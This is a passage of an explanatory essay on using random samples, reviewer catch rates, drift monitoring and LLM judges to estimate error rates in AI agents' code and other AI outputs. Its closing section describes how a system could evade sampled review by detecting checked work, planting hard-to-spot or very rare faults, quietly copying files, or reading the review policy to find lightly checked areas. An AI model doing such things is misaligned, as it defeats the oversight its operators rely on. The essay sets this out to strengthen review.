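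*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) covers only merged code. Between mid-2025 and early 2026, the share of agents' pull requests merged without human review fell from over 50% towards 14%, the usual rate for human work. At the company He and colleagues studied, human review instead declined as AI use grew. Agarwal and colleagues found that for 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had set the agent to work. The comparable figure for human work was 21.5%. Agents' code gets more independent review than human code if the developer who set the agent to work counts as an independent reviewer, and less if that developer counts as the author.

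The evidence on quality is just as hard to interpret. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a study by Rahman and Shihab, who found that developers modify agents' code less often than human code, but that a larger share of those modifications are corrections. People might rarely modify code because it is good or because few people use it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-written code. The extra rounds could reflect worse code or more careful reviewers.

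A random sample would answer the question more directly. A company could draw 300 merged changes at random and have developers who had no part in them review each one from scratch. At 45 minutes per change, the review would take 225 hours.

### When one flaw repeats

AI errors often come in groups. If an agent misunderstands how a project stores dates, it will probably get dates wrong in every change it makes there. Reviewers like to review related changes together, because someone who has learned how a project works can read ten changes to it much faster than ten changes to ten different projects.

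Statisticians measure this grouping with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if errors fall at random across projects, and 1 if the changes in each project are either all correct or all defective. Suppose a share p of all changes is defective. Once a reviewer finds one defective change in a project, the chance that another change from the same project is defective is ρ + (1 − ρ)p. If p is 2% and ρ is 0.5, that chance is 51%.

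When reviewers read m changes from each project, each change partly repeats what the others have already shown. The design effect measures the loss:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of checks by the design effect gives the number of independent checks that would be equally informative. For 30 projects with 10 changes each and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5, or 5.5, so 300 checks are worth about 55. By the rule of three, a clean sample then supports an upper bound of about 5.5%, where 300 independent checks would support 1%. Here is how the bound changes with the same 300 checks and the same correlation:

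| Projects | Changes read in each | Design effect | Equivalent independent checks | Upper bound if all are sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 1 | 300 | 1% |
| 100 | 3 | 2 | 150 | 2% |
| 30 | 10 | 5.5 | 55 | 5.5% |
| 10 | 30 | 15.5 | 19 | about 15% |

The adjustment is only approximate for a clean sample. Reviewers also can't estimate ρ from a clean sample, because it contains no errors to compare, so they have to estimate it from earlier samples that contained errors or assume a cautious value.

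Reviewers can avoid the problem by drawing 300 changes one at a time from the whole month's work. Clustering then doesn't weaken the claim about that month, because the chance of a clean sample depends on how many changes are defective, not on where they are. It does weaken a claim about next month, when the agents will work on new projects. If the 300 changes came from only 30 projects, the reviewers have seen how the agents perform on only those 30.

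Reading only one change per project wastes time if each project takes long to learn. Suppose learning a project takes 30 minutes and reading a change takes 10. A reviewer with a fixed number of hours then learns the most by reading √((30/10) × (1 − ρ)/ρ) changes per project, where ρ is the correlation between results for changes in the same project. That is about two changes when ρ is 0.5 and seven or eight when ρ is 0.05.

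What counts as one item matters for the same reason. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), researchers at Apple and TU Darmstadt, studied how to check the labels that people attach to AI training data. In *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, they advise sampling whole sentences or images, because labels within one sentence often depend on each other. In software, the natural unit is the whole pull request, which is defective if anything in it is wrong.

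Clustering also makes errors easier to remove. A developer who finds one mishandled date can search the project for the rest.

### How many errors do checkers catch?

If reviewers catch 80% of the defects in the items they check, they will find defects at a rate of 0.8p when the true rate is p. Finding no defects in a sample of 299 items then shows that 0.8p is under 1%, so p is under 1.25%. To support a claim that p is under 1%, they would need to find no defects in about 373 items.

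Some checkers catch far fewer than 80% of errors. *EduPanel* (2026) describes an AI system that rates teaching videos. Experts who checked its ratings caught 44% of the errors that researchers had planted. At that catch rate, the upper bound on the defect rate from a clean sample of 299 would rise to about 2.3%. The experts also objected to 10% of the correct ratings. If 1% of 300 outputs were defective, reviewers like these would flag one or two of the three real defects and about 30 sound outputs. Someone would then have to re-examine the flagged items, because chance alone could change the number of false alarms by ten either way, so the number of flags wouldn't reveal how many defects there were.

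Checkers are especially likely to miss an error when they see the AI's answer before forming their own. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The researchers had made up the suggestions, and 12 of the last 40 were wrong, a far higher error rate than a hospital would tolerate.

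Training may not stop reviewers from being misled by AI errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports on 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT about six invented cases. Those whose ChatGPT answers contained planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial with 72 AI-trained physicians in which half of the AI's recommendations contained serious errors. Some physicians also saw a figure for ChatGPT's general accuracy and a rating of each recommendation based on three other AI models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% range 1.4 to 13.9).

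Sampled review should be compared with item-by-item review as people actually do it. At 16 clinics in Kenya, clinicians could ask an AI system for advice during a consultation and were free to ignore it. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians examined 1,469 of these consultations, about 1.9% of all consultations at the clinics. The AI had given potentially harmful advice in 115 of them. The clinicians adopted that advice fully in 25 cases and partly in 42, and rejected it in the other 48 (42%). Follow-up found no patients harmed as a result. The AI also removed or reduced a risk in the clinician's own notes in 118 consultations, so the clinics may well have been safer with it.

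Other evidence is more encouraging. In the trial described in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, 6.5% of the AI's responses contained clinically significant made-up content, and cardiologists usually noticed it. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Someone who took part in a conversation can easily see that the software misheard a drug's name, but a radiologist deciding whether a faint shadow matters has nothing so definite to compare an AI's suggestion with.

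Even poor item-by-item review removes more errors than careful review of a sample. Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs are defective. Reviewers who read them all and catch 44% of the defects leave 56. Reviewers who check 300 outputs and catch 80% of the defects in them correct two or three and leave 97 or 98. But the sample provides an estimate of the error rate, which reading everything can't do unless someone knows how many errors the readers missed. With only 300 items to check, it is also practical for reviewers to work without seeing the AI's answer, which avoids the deference that the mammogram readers showed.

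### Measuring the checkers

A firm can measure its reviewers' catch rate by planting errors, as some Welsh laboratories did with Pap smears, or by giving the same items to two people who work separately. If one reviewer finds 20 defects and the other finds 16, with 12 in common, the first caught 12 of the second's 16 (75%) and the second caught 12 of the first's 20 (60%). The estimated total is 20 × 16 ÷ 12, or about 27, of which the two found 24 between them. This assumes that the reviewers agree on what counts as a defect, and radiologists scoring disputed reports often didn't. It also assumes that one reviewer's misses don't depend on the other's. If some errors are hard for everyone to spot, the estimated total will be too low.

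Other AI systems can serve as extra checkers, but they vary widely in how many errors they catch. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026). The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the catch rate in machine-learning papers ranged from under 3% to about 81%. Neither study shows how well a system would check a particular firm's work, so the firm would have to test the system on that work.

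Both people and machines tend to miss omissions. In Litvak's test, the seven errors that every system missed were all information he had deleted. According to the review of medical note-taking, omissions are harder to spot than mistakes in the text. A reviewer of AI-written code should therefore use the request to list what the change ought to contain, such as a check that the user has permission, before reading the agent's code.

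What the checker knows beforehand also matters, at least when the checker is an AI. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a reviewer of short AI-written financial briefs, some containing one planted wrong figure. The model could look up the true figures one line at a time. It checked nearly everything or almost nothing depending on the error rate stated in its prompt, much like a buyer following Deming's all-or-none rule. A firm that wants an AI to measure an error rate shouldn't tell it what rate to expect.

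### When the system changes

As in document review, a firm has to test again when the supplier replaces the model, someone edits the prompt or a new kind of case arrives, because the outputs then form a new lot. If the outputs are short answers, such as a category or a date taken from a lease, the firm can run the new model or prompt on items that people have already checked and have them read only the answers that changed. This doesn't help when the cases have changed, because it tests only old ones.

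Other changes can come without warning, as when a supplier updates a model or the mix of cases drifts over months. To detect them, reviewers need a regular sample and an error limit set in advance. Suppose a firm normally finds errors in 2% of outputs and checks a random 100 each week. If it investigates whenever a week's sample contains six or more errors, it will get a false alarm about once in 65 weeks. If the error rate jumps to 6%, the firm will usually notice within two weeks, but noticing a rise to 4% takes almost five weeks on average.

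A running total makes better use of the same samples. Each week the firm adds the number of errors found and subtracts three, which is midway between the two expected at the normal rate and the four expected at double that rate. The firm resets the total to zero if it falls below zero, and investigates when it reaches four. False alarms then occur about once in 90 weeks, and the firm detects a doubling of the error rate in about four weeks. This works better than judging each week separately because the total accumulates over a run of slightly bad weeks, each of which would pass on its own.

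Monitoring the inputs takes even less work. A firm can count the requests of each type that arrive each week without anyone reading an output, and draw an extra sample when the mix changes.

In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) expects organisations that use AI on personal data to do much of this. Its *Statistical accuracy* guidance calls for a test plan that states the sampling method and size, target accuracy rates and error tolerances, and for senior managers to sign off the results. After launch, organisations should test regularly, set thresholds that trigger further tests, and keep earlier versions of the model to go back to if the system drifts. The ICO lets each organisation choose its sample size and tolerances but expects it to write them down, which is more than the RICS rule on dip samples requires. The guidance is under review because of a change in the law.

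The managers' signature covers the system's test results. It doesn't replace anyone's approval of a particular output where another law requires that.

### Fewer checks for a yes or no

A firm can often check fewer items to decide whether to release a lot than to estimate its error rate. Klie and colleagues compared the two approaches on sets of labelled text. For the release decision, their strict target was to accept at least 99% of lots with 1% errors and at most 10% of lots with 3% errors. Their relaxed target was to accept at least 95% of lots with 2% errors and at most 20% of lots with 5% errors. To estimate the error rate, they calculated the sample needed for a margin of error of one percentage point (strict) or two (relaxed).

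They applied the plans to two well-known datasets whose error rates were already known. CoNLL 2003, used to train systems to recognise names, had errors in 6.4% of its sentences. IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled as positive or negative, had errors in 2.0%. The table shows the average number of items reviewers would have to check:

| Dataset and target | Fixed sample, then accept or reject | One item at a time, stopping early | Estimating the error rate |
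|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL 2003, strict | 585 | 92 | 803–1,389 |
| CoNLL 2003, relaxed | 278 | 98 | 288–443 |
| IMDB, strict | 682 | 462 | 992–1,993 |
| IMDB, relaxed | 305 | 155 | 260–501 |

The ranges in the last column depend on the error rate the firm assumes when planning the sample. Klie and colleagues conclude that acceptance sampling can cut the number of checks by up to half. The saving isn't guaranteed, since the fixed sample in the last row is larger than the smallest sample for estimation.

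The method in the middle column is called sequential sampling. After each item, the reviewer calculates how much more likely the results so far would be at the bad error rate than at the good one. With the strict target and a large lot, the reviewer can accept after 113 sound items in a row. Each defect adds about 54 to the number of sound items needed, and the reviewer rejects the lot if defects come too quickly. The method is fastest for lots that are clearly good or clearly bad. The error rate of the IMDB labels fell between the strict target's 1% and 3%, so the reviewer had to check more items, and whether the plan accepted the lot depended largely on chance.

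A firm that stops sampling early learns less about the error rate. A run of 113 sound items is enough to accept a lot under the strict target, but it supports an upper bound on the error rate no tighter than about 2.6%. Sequential sampling therefore suits a decision about this week's updates better than a promise to clients about accuracy. It also assumes that errors are independent, so the reviewer should draw items from across the whole lot.

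### Rare errors that do serious damage

Suppose AI agents made 10,000 changes to a company's software last month, and 500 of them affected payments or passwords. A random sample of 300 would include about 15 of the 500. Even if all 15 were sound, up to about 18% of the 500 could be defective.

With a stratified sample, reviewers could check 200 of the 500 sensitive changes and 100 of the other 9,500. If they found no defects, they could be 95% confident that at most five of the 500 sensitive changes, or 1%, were defective. The company would know more about the sensitive changes, but the upper bound for the other 9,500 would rise to about 3%.

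If the reviewers found defects, they would have to weight each group's defect rate by its share of the lot, as with the extra rechecks of Pap smears from higher-risk women. For example, eight defects in the 200 sensitive changes sampled would be a rate of 4%, and one in the 100 others would be 1%. Sensitive changes make up 5% of the lot, so the estimated rate for all 10,000 changes would be 0.05 × 4% + 0.95 × 1%, or 1.15%.

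The company can also have an AI model, called a judge, score every change. The judge's scores are cheap but may be wrong in a consistent direction, and scoring more items doesn't remove that bias. Prediction-powered inference uses a small human-checked sample to correct it. In the basic version:

estimated defect rate = average judge score over all N items + average of (human verdict − judge score) over the n items that people checked

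Suppose people's verdicts and the judge's scores are both 1 for a defective change and 0 for a sound one. The judge flags 5.6% of 20,000 changes. People check a random 500 without seeing the judge's scores and find 20 defects, or 4%. The judge flagged 25 of the same 500, or 5%, so it overstated the defect rate in the sample by one percentage point. Subtracting that point from 5.6% gives an estimate of 4.6% for the whole lot. This is higher than the 4% people found because the judge flagged a smaller share of the sample than of the lot.

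The gain in precision depends on how closely the judge's scores agree with the human reviewers' findings. If 18 of the defects people found were among the 25 that the judge flagged, the margin of error is about 1.2 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for the human sample alone. The 500 human checks combined with the judge's scores are then about as precise as 1,000 human checks alone. A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge's scores less weight when the judge is poor, and at a weight of zero the estimate uses only the human sample.

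Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, suggests that this is worth doing when the squared correlation between the judge's scores and the human verdicts is at least 0.4, and that a judge below 0.2 is too poor to use. In the example it is about 0.63. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human-checked items. He also warns against the common practice of showing that a judge agrees well with people and then treating its scores as if people had given them. In one of his demonstrations, a judge with "substantial agreement" produced a finding that looked highly significant but was false.

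The method corrects the judge's errors, but it takes the human verdicts as correct. If people miss a fifth of the defects, the estimate will be about a fifth too low. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most methods of this kind assume that the choice of items to review doesn't depend on earlier results. Reviewers who choose what to check next based on where they last found an error need a version designed for that.

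An accurate estimate also doesn't fix any code. To fix defects, the company could have people read all 1,120 flagged changes and use the random sample to estimate how many defects are in the rest. In the example, people found two defects among the 475 sampled changes that the judge hadn't flagged. That implies about 80 defects among the 18,880 unflagged changes, with an upper bound of about 250.

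### Systems that may behave differently under review

A sample is good evidence only if the sampled outputs are like the others. They might not be if the system can detect which work someone will check. For example, Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests because their software detected the test conditions and ran the engine more cleanly.

The basic precaution is to choose the sample after the outputs are final. The agents finish the week's changes, the company stores a copy that the agents can't alter, and then someone draws random numbers to pick the changes for review. An agent can't do better work on the sampled changes if nobody has picked them yet, so deliberate faults are as likely to turn up in the sample as honest mistakes.

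Even when a faulty item is in the sample, the reviewer has to recognise the fault. A system trying to hide something would choose faults that reviewers tend to miss, so a catch rate measured on ordinary mistakes would overstate how many of its faults they catch. It could also act very rarely, and a single harmful change among 10,000 has only a 3% chance of being in a random sample of 300.

Random selection also can't reveal harm that leaves no trace in the output. An agent might copy confidential files elsewhere while writing a good change. To find that, reviewers would have to sample records of what the agent did as well as its output.

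A harder problem is that a system might behave well only while sampling continues, and change when it ends or when the company cuts the sampling rate for a type of work. AI coding agents can often read a company's internal documents, which may include its review policy. If reviewers check 40% of payment changes and 1% of the rest, an agent that reads the policy could learn where its work is least likely to be checked. The company can hide those rates from the agents, but a clean record under sampling still can't show how the agents would behave without it.
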